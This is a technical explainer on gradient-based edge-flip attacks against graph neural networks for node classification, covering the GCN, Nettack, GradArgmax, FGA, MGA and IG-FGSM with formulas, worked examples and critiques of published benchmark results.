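# Targeted edge attacks on graph neural networks: FGA, IG-FGSM and SGA, and their transfer from surrogate models

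## Graph neural networks and attacks on a single node

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Its most common task is node classification, in which the model is given one large graph and the labels of a few nodes, and predicts the labels of the rest. The model classifies each node partly from the nodes around it, so an attacker who adds or deletes a handful of edges can change the model's prediction for one chosen node without altering that node's own features. A fraudster might do this by befriending well-regarded accounts on a social network. Researchers began to study such attacks on graph neural networks in 2018. FGA (fast gradient attack, 2018), IG-FGSM (the fast gradient sign method with integrated gradients, 2019) and SGA (simplified gradient-based attack, 2020) all choose edges using the gradients of a model, usually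 a surrogate that the attacker trains locally to stand in for the victim, the model under attack.

### Node classification and the GCN

The usual test case is a citation graph. Each node is a paper, each edge is an undirected citation link, and each paper has a feature vector that records which words occur in it. Cora, which nearly every paper on the subject uses, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 links, 1,433 word features and 7 classes such as "neural networks" and "theory". Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all. The setting was transductive, meaning that the features and links of all the other papers were also available during training and only those papers' labels were missing.

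Kipf and Welling's model is the graph convolutional network, or GCN. Let $N$ be the number of nodes. The adjacency matrix $A$ has $N$ rows and $N$ columns, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and $A_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node a self-loop, an edge to itself, so that its own features count too: $\tilde{A} = A + I$. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds the row sums of $\tilde{A}$, so $\tilde{D}_{ii} = d_i + 1$, where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$ (its number of edges). The normalised adjacency matrix is then

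$$\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2} \tilde{A} \tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

and its entry for two linked nodes is $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$. If a paper with one link cites a paper with three, the cited paper enters with weight $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 4} \approx 0.35$ and the paper itself with weight $1/2$. People describe this as averaging over neighbours, though as the example shows the weights need not add up to one. The two-layer GCN is

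$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left( \hat{A} \, \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \hat{A} X W^{(0)} \right) W^{(1)} \right)$$

$X$ is the feature matrix, with one row per node. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours, and the learned weight matrix $W^{(0)}$ turns the mixture into a shorter hidden vector. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer mixes the hidden vectors over neighbours again, and $W^{(1)}$ turns them into one score per class. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, so $Z_{ic}$ is the predicted probability that node $i$ belongs to class $c$. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single node is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of its true class.

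Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, suspected that most of the benefit came from the averaging and not from the ReLU. They removed it, which lets the two weight matrices collapse into a single matrix $W$:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left( \hat{A}^2 X W \right)$$

This is the two-layer form of the simplified graph convolution (SGC); with $K$ layers the exponent becomes $K$. Its accuracy was comparable to the GCN's on the citation graphs, and using it to compute attacks takes little computation because it has no nonlinearity between the features and the class scores. The scores are linear in the features $X$ but not in the edges, because $\hat{A}$ is applied twice and each edge also affects the degrees used in the normalisation.

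In both formulas, only features and edges near the target can affect its prediction. The second multiplication by $\hat{A}$ combines the hidden vectors of the target and its neighbours, each of which already combines the features of that node's own neighbours. A paper three links away contributes nothing, because the corresponding entry of $\hat{A}^2$ is zero. Edges can affect the prediction from slightly farther away than features, because a new link from a node two steps away to some distant node raises the nearer node's degree and so reduces its weight. Flipping an edge with neither end within two steps of the target does not change the prediction unless the model is retrained.

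### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

The attacker picks a target node $t$ with true class $y$ and wants the victim to assign it any other class. The only permitted move is an edge flip, which adds an absent edge or deletes a present one, and the budget $\Delta$ caps the number of flips. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, set out the problem in the form that later work took over. Without the feature changes that they also allowed, it is

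$$\max_{A'} \left( \max_{c \neq y} \ln Z'_{tc} - \ln Z'_{ty} \right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{u<v} \left| A_{uv} - A'_{uv} \right| \leq \Delta$$

where $A'$ is the changed adjacency matrix and $Z'$ the victim's output on the changed graph. The bracket is positive exactly when the victim misclassifies the target.

Attack budgets are small. Zügner and colleagues allowed $d_t + 2$ flips, two more than the target's degree, because nodes with many edges are harder to attack. *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced FGA, mentions changing 1 to 6 of a network's more than 5,000 links. Even three flips, all at the target's own edges, can be combined in about 3.3 billion ways on Cora, so practical attacks score the flips individually and take the best.

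An attack also assumes that the target's true class has stayed the same. This is hard to check, so researchers keep the budget small instead. A paper that now cites ten papers on another subject may really belong to that subject. Zügner and colleagues also rejected any flip that visibly disturbed the graph's degree distribution, reasoning that a defender might look there first.

In a direct attack, the attacker flips only edges that touch the target node, while in an indirect attack, the attacker flips edges elsewhere and relies on the averaging to carry the effect to the target. Zügner and colleagues call the indirect kind an influencer attack. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, where SGA first appeared, call their version an influence attack and confine it to edges of the target's neighbours. Chen and colleagues also test an "unlimited" attack that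 may flip the edge between any two nodes. Indirect attacks are much weaker than direct ones. On a version of Cora, a GCN retrained after Zügner and colleagues' direct attack classified 1% of the targets correctly, compared with 67% after their influencer attack.

That experiment used poisoning, in which the victim model is trained on the changed graph. Under evasion, the model is trained on the clean graph and then makes its prediction on the changed one. Zügner and colleagues regard poisoning as the realistic case for transductive problems, since the nodes to classify are already present at training time and a model fitted to the old graph would be out of date. Poisoning is also harder to optimise because the model's weights depend on the edge flips, so each candidate graph would in principle need its own training run. Surrogate attacks avoid this by choosing all flips against a model with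 fixed weights and retraining only afterwards.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), which re-evaluates attacks and defences in over 453,000 experiments, defines three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has full access to the victim's parameters and to the labels, a black-box attacker has neither, and a gray-box attacker has the training data and labels, and can therefore train a surrogate. The attacks described here usually assume a gray-box attacker. In Li and colleagues' version, the attacker has the graph, the node features and the labels, but not the victim's architecture or parameters. Chen and colleagues expected edge flips chosen on one model to work on others because many such models have similar decision boundaries.

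Papers use these terms inconsistently, which makes published comparisons easy to misread. Chen and colleagues call their attack white-box when the victim is a GCN and black-box when it is another model. Li and colleagues describe training a surrogate as a way to mount a black-box attack. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) uses the compromise term "transfer-based black-box" for gradient attacks that go through a surrogate. A table in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lists FGA as a white-box evasion attack, although Chen and colleagues retrained the GCN on the changed graph, which makes their test a poisoning test. Checking what the attacker had access to and whether the victim was retrained is safer than relying on the label.

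### Margin and misclassification rate

Two numbers describe the outcome. The classification margin belongs to a single node: it is the probability of the true class minus that of the most probable wrong class. It lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the victim misclassifies the node. Take an invented target in a graph with three classes:

| | True class | Second class | Third class | Margin |
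|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| After one flip | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| After two flips | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.26 |

The first edge flip removes most of the margin, but an attack limited to one flip counts as a failure because the predicted label has not changed. A second flip changes the label, so the attack succeeds with a budget of two.

The misclassification rate belongs to a set of targets and is the share that the victim labels wrongly after the attack. If 14 of 50 targets end up with a negative margin, the rate is 28%. When the victim classified all 50 correctly beforehand, the same figure is also the attack success rate. Otherwise the two differ. In Zügner and colleagues' experiment the retrained GCN got only 90% of the targets right on the clean graph, so about a tenth of them would have counted as misclassified with no attack at all.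 (Their table gives the share still classified *correctly*, so low numbers there mean a strong attack.)

### Why gradients suit edges badly

Gradient attacks started with images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which changes an image $x$ by

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y) \right)$$

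where $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $y$ the correct label and $\epsilon$ a small step size. Every pixel moves by the same tiny amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Their explanation of why this works is that networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and average weight size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$, so with enough pixels a great many invisible changes add up to a large one. One of their examples used an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

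An edge cannot be changed gradually, because each entry of $A$ is either 0 or 1. The attacker can only flip entries, and the budget permits a few flips rather than thousands of small changes. The GCN formula accepts fractional entries, so the loss has a derivative with respect to $A_{ij}$, but that derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change in the edge's strength. The attacker has to extrapolate from it to the effect of a full flip.

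In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019; a different group from the one behind SGC) give a simple example of how gradients can mislead an attacker. If $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises $f$ by 1, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so an attacker who relied on the gradient would miss a useful flip. They also point out that following the gradient may mean raising an entry that is already 1.

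The averaging also causes errors, even in a model with no ReLU. In the simplified case where a target's score is the plain mean of $n$ values, its own and its neighbours', adding a neighbour shifts the mean by $n/(n+1)$ times what the gradient predicts, and deleting one shifts it by $n/(n-1)$ times the prediction. For a target with two neighbours, $n = 3$ and the factors are 0.75 and 1.5, so a deletion has twice the effect of an insertion when their gradients are of equal size. The discrepancy shrinks as the target's degree grows, but most papers in a citation graph have few links.

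### Nettack and GradArgmax

Zügner and colleagues' answer was to do without edge gradients. Their method, Nettack, first trains a linearised GCN on the clean graph, with the same formula $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2 X W)$ that appeared as SGC the following year. Softmax rescales all of a node's classes together, so Nettack can drop it and compare raw scores. The score of a candidate flip is

$$s = \max_{c \neq y} \left[ \hat{A}'^2 X W \right]_{tc} - \left[ \hat{A}'^2 X W \right]_{ty}$$

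with $\hat{A}'$ the normalised matrix *after* the flip. This is the surrogate's true response to the whole jump, with no extrapolation. The product $XW$ stays fixed, so only the target's row of $\hat{A}'^2$ needs recomputing, and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of it in constant time. Nettack makes the best-scoring flip that passes the degree test, or a change to a word feature if that scores higher, and repeats until it has spent the budget.

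They compared this with a version of FGSM adapted to give 0/1 results, and plotted gradients against the actual change in loss for individual entries of $A$. The two often disagreed, sometimes in sign. The FGSM attack was still nearly as effective as Nettack on two citation graphs, but much less effective on a network of political blogs. On the version of Cora above, the retrained GCN classified 1% of targets correctly after Nettack and 3% after the FGSM attack, compared with 61% after adding random edges to nodes of other classes. On Citeseer, the other citation graph, it classified 2% correctly after Nettack and 7% after FGSM. On the political blogs, the figures were 6% and 41%.

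*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a gradient-based attack called GradArgmax. The method gives every pair of nodes a coefficient, equal to 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not, and differentiates the loss with respect to these coefficients. It then picks the pair whose gradient has the largest magnitude, adding an edge if the gradient is positive and deleting the edge if it is negative. Dai and colleagues class GradArgmax as white-box because it differentiates through the victim model itself.

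Their node classification experiments allowed only one edge deletion per target, within two steps of it, because they worried that larger changes would alter the correct label. GradArgmax lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 71.3%. Trying every permitted deletion, which no method can beat, lowered it to 70.7%, and a random change lowered it to 78.5%. The gaps were about the same size on Citeseer and Pubmed, a third citation graph. The gradient therefore ranked single deletions almost perfectly, despite any errors in its values. But since every candidate was a deletion, the mismatch between insertions and deletions could not hurt the attack.

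Scoring insertions as well as deletions is hard mainly because a graph has far more pairs of nodes than edges. Cora has 5,429 edges but about 3.7 million pairs of nodes. Dai and colleagues' largest graph, one day of e-commerce transactions with 2.4 million nodes, has about 2.8 trillion pairs. Li and colleagues note that GradArgmax stores the graph as a list of existing edges to save computing resources, so it has no gradients for absent edges.

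## How FGA scores edges with a gradient

FGA computes a gradient for every pair of nodes, linked or not, so it can add edges as well as delete them. It recomputes the gradients after each change. Chen and colleagues were concerned with privacy as much as security. For example, a member of a social network might want to rewire a few links so that an analyst's model no longer identifies them correctly.

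### From the loss to a flip

The attack starts with a two-layer GCN trained on the clean graph. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 10% of the nodes formed the training set and another 10% the validation set. The weights then stay fixed while FGA chooses edges. For the target node $t$ with true class $y$, the attacker takes the cross-entropy loss of that node alone:

$$L_t = -\ln Z_{ty}$$

Raising $L_t$ pushes the target out of its class without fixing in advance which class it should land in.

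Training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights. FGA differentiates it with respect to the adjacency matrix instead:

$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

A single backward pass through the network yields all $N^2$ of these values. An undirected edge occupies two entries, $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$, which the differentiation treats as separate variables, so their gradients usually differ. FGA averages them:

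$$\hat{g}_{ij} = \hat{g}_{ji} = \frac{g_{ij} + g_{ji}}{2}$$

It also sets the diagonal to zero, which rules out changes to self-loops. (Moving both entries together would really change the loss by the sum of the two gradients, but halving every value leaves the ranking as it was.)

As in GradArgmax, a positive $\hat{g}_{ij}$ calls for adding the edge and a negative one for deleting it. Many of these flips are impossible, because the attacker cannot add an edge that already exists or delete one that doesn't. FGA discards those pairs and flips the remaining pair with the largest absolute gradient. Li and colleagues later wrote the same rule as a single score:

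$$S_{ij} = \hat{g}_{ij} \left( 1 - 2A_{ij} \right)$$

The bracket is 1 for an absent edge and −1 for a present one, so $S_{ij}$ is positive exactly when the flip is possible and the gradient predicts a higher loss. The attacker chooses the node pair with the largest $S_{ij}$.

After each flip, FGA recomputes the gradient on the changed graph and picks the next flip, until it reaches a set number of flips. Chen and colleagues describe checking for impossible flips against the original graph. From the second round on, the check has to use the current graph, since otherwise the attack could add the same edge twice.

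The unlimited, direct and indirect variants differ only in which pairs the attacker may choose from. The direct variant has $N-1$ pairs to consider. Chen and colleagues justify it by noting that people can manage their own contacts but know little about more distant ties. The indirect variant suits an attacker who controls the whole network and wants the change to be harder to spot.

### The memory cost

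GradArgmax stores a list of edges, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of edges. FGA also scores absent edges, so it needs a dense matrix with an entry for every pair of nodes, and its memory use grows with $N^2$.

Memory is not a problem for Cora, where one matrix of 32-bit numbers takes about 29 MB. For Pubmed, with 19,717 nodes, the same matrix takes about 1.6 GB, and an attack has to hold several matrices of this size at once, including the normalised adjacency matrix and the gradient. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) puts the total for an attack on Pubmed at around 20 GB. A graph with ten times as many nodes would need a hundred times as much memory.

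Geisler and colleagues explain that there is no trivial way to avoid quadratic memory use, because an attack must represent a possible edge explicitly to obtain a gradient for it. Their method, PR-BCD, works on a random block of node pairs at a time, keeps the promising ones and redraws the rest. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) still describes gradient-based edge attacks as usually requiring quadratic memory.

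For a single target in a sparse graph, most of that memory holds zeros, because the gradient is zero for any pair of nodes that are both more than two steps from the target. A direct attack needs only the target's row of the matrix, which contains every pair it may flip.

FGA runs faster than Nettack. Chen and colleagues timed direct FGA and Nettack on Cora and found that running time was proportional to the number of flips for both, but Nettack took far longer per flip. They attribute this to Nettack's check on the degree distribution. Nettack also has to score its candidates one by one, whereas FGA gets its whole ranking from one backward pass.

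### A worked example

A model with a single averaging layer can show where the gradient goes wrong. Suppose each node's score is the evidence for the wrong class minus the evidence for the right one, and the model averages the scores of the target and its neighbours. It misclassifies the target when the average is above zero. The target's score is −1 and its two neighbours' scores are −1 and −0.5, so the average is −0.833. Two nodes not linked to the target, with scores of +2 and +1, are candidates for new edges.

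Let $n$ be the number of values in the average (here three), $f$ the average and $s$ the score of the node at the other end of an edge. Giving a new edge the fractional strength $a$ changes the average to

$$f(a) = \frac{nf + as}{n + a}$$

whose slope at $a = 0$ is $(s-f)/n$. The slope for an existing edge at full strength has the same form. For the +2 candidate it is $(2 + 0.833)/3 = 0.944$. The four possible direct flips compare as follows:

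| Flip | Gradient | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the +2 node | 0.944 | +0.944 | +0.708 |
| Add the +1 node | 0.611 | +0.611 | +0.458 |
| Delete the −1 neighbour | −0.056 | +0.056 | +0.083 |
| Delete the −0.5 neighbour | 0.111 | −0.111 | −0.167 |

(Strictly, FGA differentiates the loss and not the average. With two classes, and the average read as log-odds, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^f)$, and its gradients are those in the table times the predicted probability of the wrong class. That factor is the same for every edge, so the ranking does not change. It does approach zero when the model is very sure of itself, and then all the gradients nearly vanish, a problem that Li and colleagues had to correct for in SGA.)

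The sign rule excludes deleting the edge to the −0.5 neighbour, because that edge already exists and its gradient is positive. FGA instead adds an edge to the +2 node. This changes the average to −0.125, so the model still classifies the target correctly. The gradient had predicted an average of +0.111, which would have completed the attack in one flip.

The average now has four values, and the gradients have changed. The gradient is 0.281 for adding the +1 node and −0.219 for deleting the −1 neighbour, so FGA adds the +1 node. This brings the average to +0.1 and flips the label. Deleting the −1 neighbour would have brought it to +0.167, so the flip with the larger gradient had the smaller effect. Deleting the −0.5 neighbour would have hurt the attack in the first round but would now help it, because the average has risen above that neighbour's score. An attacker who computed the gradients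 only once would miss this change.

Because the factor is $n/(n+1)$ for additions and $n/(n-1)$ for deletions, the gradient in this model overstates the effect of every addition and understates the effect of every deletion. When an addition and a deletion have the same true effect, the gradient's estimate for the addition is $(n+1)/(n-1)$ times its estimate for the deletion. This ratio is 3 for a target with one neighbour and 1.1 for a target with twenty. The gradient still ranks additions correctly against each other, and deletions likewise, because the error factor is the same for all edges of each type.

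In a real GCN, the degree of the node at the other end matters too. Suppose a target with two links gains an edge to a node with one link. The gradient is computed with a weight of $1/\sqrt{3 \cdot 2} \approx 0.41$ for the new neighbor, but after the flip the weight is $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 3} \approx 0.29$. For a new neighbor with ten links, the two weights are 0.17 and 0.14, a smaller relative error. So the gradient probably overrates candidates with few links, though other terms in the GCN also change with the flip.

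In practice FGA rarely deletes edges, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) observed in *MGA*, which introduces a variant with momentum. The bias towards additions may contribute, but I would expect few deletions even without it. Most of a target's neighbours belong to its own class and are therefore close to the average, so removing one gains little. There are also thousands of possible edges to add and only a handful to delete.

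Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, trace the extrapolation error to a gradient that changes during the flip. In the example, the slope for the +2 node falls from 0.944 to 0.531 as the edge goes from absent to full strength. Liu and colleagues also found that gradients vary with the surrogate's random starting weights, a source of error unrelated to step size. They retrained a surrogate 500 times and recorded the gradients of two edges. Flipping the edge with the higher mean gradient (about 0.007, against 0.004) did more damage, but the two ranges overlapped, so a single surrogate could rank the edges wrongly. Their attack targeted a model's overall accuracy rather than a single node, but FGA also relies on a single trained GCN.

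### Tests on a retrained GCN

Chen and colleagues tested FGA on Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs, a network of 1,490 political blogs in two classes. They drew 20 random targets from each class, allowed up to 20 flips per target, and retrained the GCN on the changed graph. They also tried the flips on five network-embedding methods. They report the attack success rate and the average number of modified links, which is the mean number of flips needed to change a target's label. A target whose label hasn't changed after 20 flips counts as 20.

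Besides Nettack, they compared FGA with two random baselines. Random attack deletes and adds links anywhere in the graph. DICE, short for "disconnect internally, connect externally", deletes some of the target's own links at random and connects the target to random nodes of other classes. Each cell gives the success rate and then the average number of modified links:

| | Unlimited FGA | Direct FGA | Indirect FGA | Nettack | DICE | Random |
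|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | 87.9%, 8.4 | 85.7%, 8.8 | 25.5%, 17.6 | 83.0%, 11.9 | 50.3%, 11.9 | 0%, 20.0 |
| Cora | 100%, 2.5 | 100%, 3.2 | 88.3%, 6.8 | 92.9%, 6.1 | 55.0%, 9.1 | 6.3%, 17.0 |
| Citeseer | 100%, 3.5 | 100%, 3.9 | 91.4%, 7.7 | 87.5%, 6.9 | 70.4%, 9.9 | 2.5%, 19.4 |

The success rates on the citation graphs are less impressive given that a paper in Cora has about four links on average, so 20 flips can outnumber its original links several times over. The number of modified links is more informative, and direct FGA needed roughly half as many flips as Nettack on both citation graphs. Indirect FGA also did surprisingly well on these graphs but mostly failed on Polblogs, where the average blog has about 25 links. An indirect flip can only change a neighbour's hidden vector, and each neighbour has less influence on the target when the target has more of them.

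The comparison with Nettack is not quite even, because Nettack rejects flips that disturb the degree distribution and FGA does not. The Polblogs result also seems inconsistent with Zügner and colleagues' experiment, in which the gradient attack did much worse than Nettack on political blogs. The budgets may explain part of the difference, because Zügner and colleagues allowed two flips more than the target's degree, which for an average blog is well above Chen and colleagues' limit of 20. Ngo and colleagues compared the attacks under a common protocol and ranked Nettack first and FGA second on homophilous graphs.

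Some baseline figures do not fit the stated definitions. If random attack succeeds on 6.3% of the Cora targets and every failure counts as 20, the average cannot be lower than 18.8, yet the reported value is 17.0. DICE on Cora has the same problem. This may be because some targets changed label partway through and changed back by the twentieth flip, and so counted as successes in one measure but not the other. FGA's figures are consistent, and its lead over the random baselines is too large for these discrepancies to matter.

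### Hub and bridge nodes

Because random targets mostly have few links, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the 40 nodes with the most links in each graph, which they call hubs, and on 40 bridge nodes. A bridge node has high betweenness centrality, meaning that a large share of the shortest paths between other nodes run through it.

| | Unlimited FGA | Direct FGA | Indirect FGA | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
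| Polblogs hubs | 50.0%, 14.8 | 45.0%, 15.3 | 5.0%, 19.7 | 10.0%, 19.0 |
| Cora hubs | 88.9%, 6.5 | 87.2%, 6.6 | 54.5%, 14.4 | 85.7%, 8.6 |
| Citeseer hubs | 100%, 5.1 | 100%, 5.2 | 65.7%, 9.8 | 97.2%, 7.9 |
| Polblogs bridges | 62.2%, 14.7 | 54.1%, 15.0 | 5.3%, 19.3 | 46.0%, 13.1 |
| Cora bridges | 92.6%, 4.6 | 88.9%, 4.8 | 55.6%, 10.9 | 86.2%, 7.1 |
| Citeseer bridges | 97.0%, 4.9 | 97.0%, 5.0 | 66.7%, 11.6 | 82.6%, 7.6 |

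Under the averaging model, hubs should be harder to attack. To lift an average $f$ of $n$ values above zero by adding nodes with score $s$, the attacker needs more than $n|f|/s$ of them, so the number of flips grows in proportion to the target's degree. With the example's average of −0.833 and enough +2 nodes available, a target with two links takes two flips, one with 20 links takes nine, and one with 60 links takes 26, which is more than the test allowed. Ngo and colleagues found the same weakness in all seven attacks they tested, with misclassification rates of only 0.05 to 0.28 for high-degree nodes.

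With at most 40 targets, small gaps mean little. Direct FGA led Nettack on the Cora hubs by 87.2% to 85.7%, a difference of less than one node, although FGA needed fewer flips there. The gap on the Polblogs hubs, 45% against 10%, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Chen and colleagues write that unlimited FGA also performs best on bridge nodes, but on Polblogs Nettack has the lower average number of modified links, 13.1 against 14.7, with each failure counted as 20. Nettack changed the labels of fewer targets, 46% against 62% for unlimited FGA, but its average is lower because its successful attacks needed only about 5 flips each, while FGA's needed about 11.

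### MGA: adding momentum

FGA is greedy. It takes whichever flip looks best now, even if another choice would have led to a better pair of flips. Chen, Chen and colleagues, a group that overlaps with FGA's, argue that it therefore gets stuck in poor local optima and fits the surrogate too closely, which makes the flips less effective on other models. Their momentum gradient attack, MGA, ranks pairs by a running total of past gradients:

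$$m^{(k)} = \mu \, m^{(k-1)} + \frac{\hat{g}^{(k)}}{\lVert \hat{g}^{(k)} \rVert_1}$$

Here $\hat{g}^{(k)}$ is the symmetrised gradient in round $k$. The division, interpreted here as division by the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, puts the rounds on a common scale. The decay factor $\mu$ is 0.5, so the previous round counts half as much as the current one, and the round before that counts a quarter as much. In the first round, $m^{(1)}$ is the gradient. The algorithm otherwise follows FGA, but selects by the largest absolute momentum instead of the largest absolute gradient.

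With momentum, a pair that ranks high in several rounds can beat a pair that ranks high in only one. But momentum doesn't reduce the error in extrapolating to a full flip. In the worked example, it would make the second-round mistake more likely, because in the first round adding the +1 node already had a much larger gradient than deleting the −1 neighbour. Momentum also doesn't help with the randomness of training, since MGA trains its GCN only once. Liu and colleagues also carry gradients over between rounds, but they retrain the surrogate in each round, so their momentum averages over different sets of weights.

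The reported gains are large. These are the average numbers of modified links for direct attacks on a GCN:

| | Random targets: FGA | MGA | Hubs: FGA | MGA | Bridges: FGA | MGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | 8.8 | 3.7 | 15.3 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 13.9 |
| Cora | 3.2 | 1.9 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Citeseer | 3.9 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

On random Polblogs targets, the success rate of the direct attack also rose, from 85.7% to 97.9%. On random Cora targets, however, the success rate of the indirect attack fell from 88.3% to 84.4%, and the attack needed 8.9 flips instead of 6.8.

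Momentum may not account for all of this difference. The FGA figures are identical to those published in 2018, so the comparison appears to be between new MGA runs and old FGA runs, with a different trained GCN and possibly different random targets. Given the same GCN, the two attacks make the same first flip, because momentum has no past gradients to use. On the Citeseer bridge nodes, MGA would then need about one more flip on average, compared with four for FGA. The gain is smaller for the single target that Chen, Chen and colleagues illustrate, where both attacks add the same first two edges, and MGA succeeds on the third flip and FGA on the fourth.

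Chen, Chen and colleagues also hid part of the Polblogs graph from the attacker by removing each link with a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The targets were nodes with more links than average. FGA and MGA both weakened only slightly as more links were hidden, and MGA remained more effective. An attacker who can see only part of a network can therefore still find damaging flips, at least on this graph.

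## How IG-FGSM scores edges with integrated gradients

FGA and MGA score an edge flip using gradients computed at graphs where every edge is either present or absent. Wu and colleagues instead average the gradient as the edge goes from absent to present. This technique, integrated gradients, comes from work on explaining the predictions of image classifiers.

### What a single slope can miss

Let $F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, where $x$ is the strength of an edge, 0 when absent and 1 when present. $F$ is zero until $x$ reaches 0.5 and then rises with slope 1, so adding the edge raises $F$ by 0.5. An attacker who uses only the slope at $x = 0$, which is 0, concludes that adding the edge has no effect. If the edge is present and the attacker is considering deleting it, the slope at $x = 1$ is 1, which predicts that $F$ will fall by 1, twice the true amount. The average slope from $x = 0$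 to $x = 1$ is 0.5, which gives the correct size of the change for both adding and deleting the edge.

(Wu and colleagues' own example, plain $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, is less convincing. Its slope at 0 is undefined, software merely sets it to 0 by convention, and the slope just above 0 is already correct.)

A GCN contains many such thresholds. Each hidden unit applies a ReLU to a mixture of features from neighbouring nodes, and the unit passes no gradient back while that mixture is negative. A new edge might push the mixture above zero and switch the unit on, but the gradient at the current graph doesn't reflect that effect.

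### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted to divide a network's output among its input features. Their method needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. It follows the straight line from $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and collects the gradients along the way. The integrated gradient of feature $i$ is

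$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the position on the line. The integral is the average slope for feature $i$, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature travels.

These scores have a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

It follows from calculus. A small step $d\alpha$ along the line changes $F$ by the sum of each feature's slope times the amount that feature changes, and adding up these changes in $F$ gives the total change from baseline to input. If $x$ and $x'$ differ in a single feature, that feature's score is the entire change in output, regardless of how $F$ varies between them. In the ReLU example, the score is 0.5.

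Integrated gradients are attractive for edge flips because only one feature changes, so completeness fixes its score. When several features change at once, completeness fixes only the total of their scores, and different paths between the same two points can divide that total differently. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) list completeness as a property of path methods in general, which include integration along curved or stepwise paths. They also note that later papers found counterexamples to the 2017 claim that integrated gradients are the unique method satisfying certain axioms.

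### Two baselines and one ranking

Wu and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the adjacency matrix, with a separate baseline for each kind of flip. For deletions, the baseline is the all-zero matrix, and the path runs from an empty graph to the current one. For additions, the baseline is the all-one matrix, and the path runs between the current graph and one in which every pair of nodes is linked. Additions need their own baseline because an absent edge has the value 0 in both the current graph and the all-zero matrix. With the all-zero baseline, the factor in front of the integral would be 0, giving every possible addition a score of 0.

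In practice, an average over $m$ evenly spaced points replaces the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left. \frac{\partial F}{\partial A_{ij}} \right|_{A^{(k)}}$$

For existing edges, the intermediate graphs are $A^{(k)} = \frac{k}{m} A$. For absent edges, the path that Wu and colleagues describe in words amounts to $A^{(k)} = A + \frac{k}{m}(\mathbf{1} - A)$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the all-one matrix. One pass along each path scores all the edges of that kind. Wu and colleagues do not fix $m$, but raise it for targets with a low classification margin until performance stabilises. Doubling $m$ reuses the gradients already computed.

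The attack then sorts the possible flips once and works down the list until it has used up the budget. It can treat word features in the same way and merge the two lists, though the printed pseudocode has the merge backwards and flips the feature when the edge has the higher score. With 20 steps and two baselines, scoring the edges takes 40 backward passes regardless of the budget. FGA takes one pass per flip, so it needs far fewer at the usual budgets of a few flips. For a single target, FGA can also save memory by skipping entries of the gradient matrix. IG-FGSM can skip hardly any, because its path for additions partly links every pair of nodes, which puts every node one step from the target.

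A list sorted only once, at the start, also can't reflect changes in an edit's effect between rounds, even if every score on it is exact. In the FGA example, a deletion that would have hurt the attack in the first round would have helped it in the second.

### Integrating the loss or the class score

The attacks integrate the gradient of a function $F$, which is the loss in IG-FGSM and a class probability in IG-JSMA. IG-JSMA is named after the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, an attack on image classifiers that picks inputs to change by their effect on the class outputs. In the untargeted form, where any wrong label counts as success, the attacker uses IG-JSMA to try to lower the probability of the class the model currently predicts.

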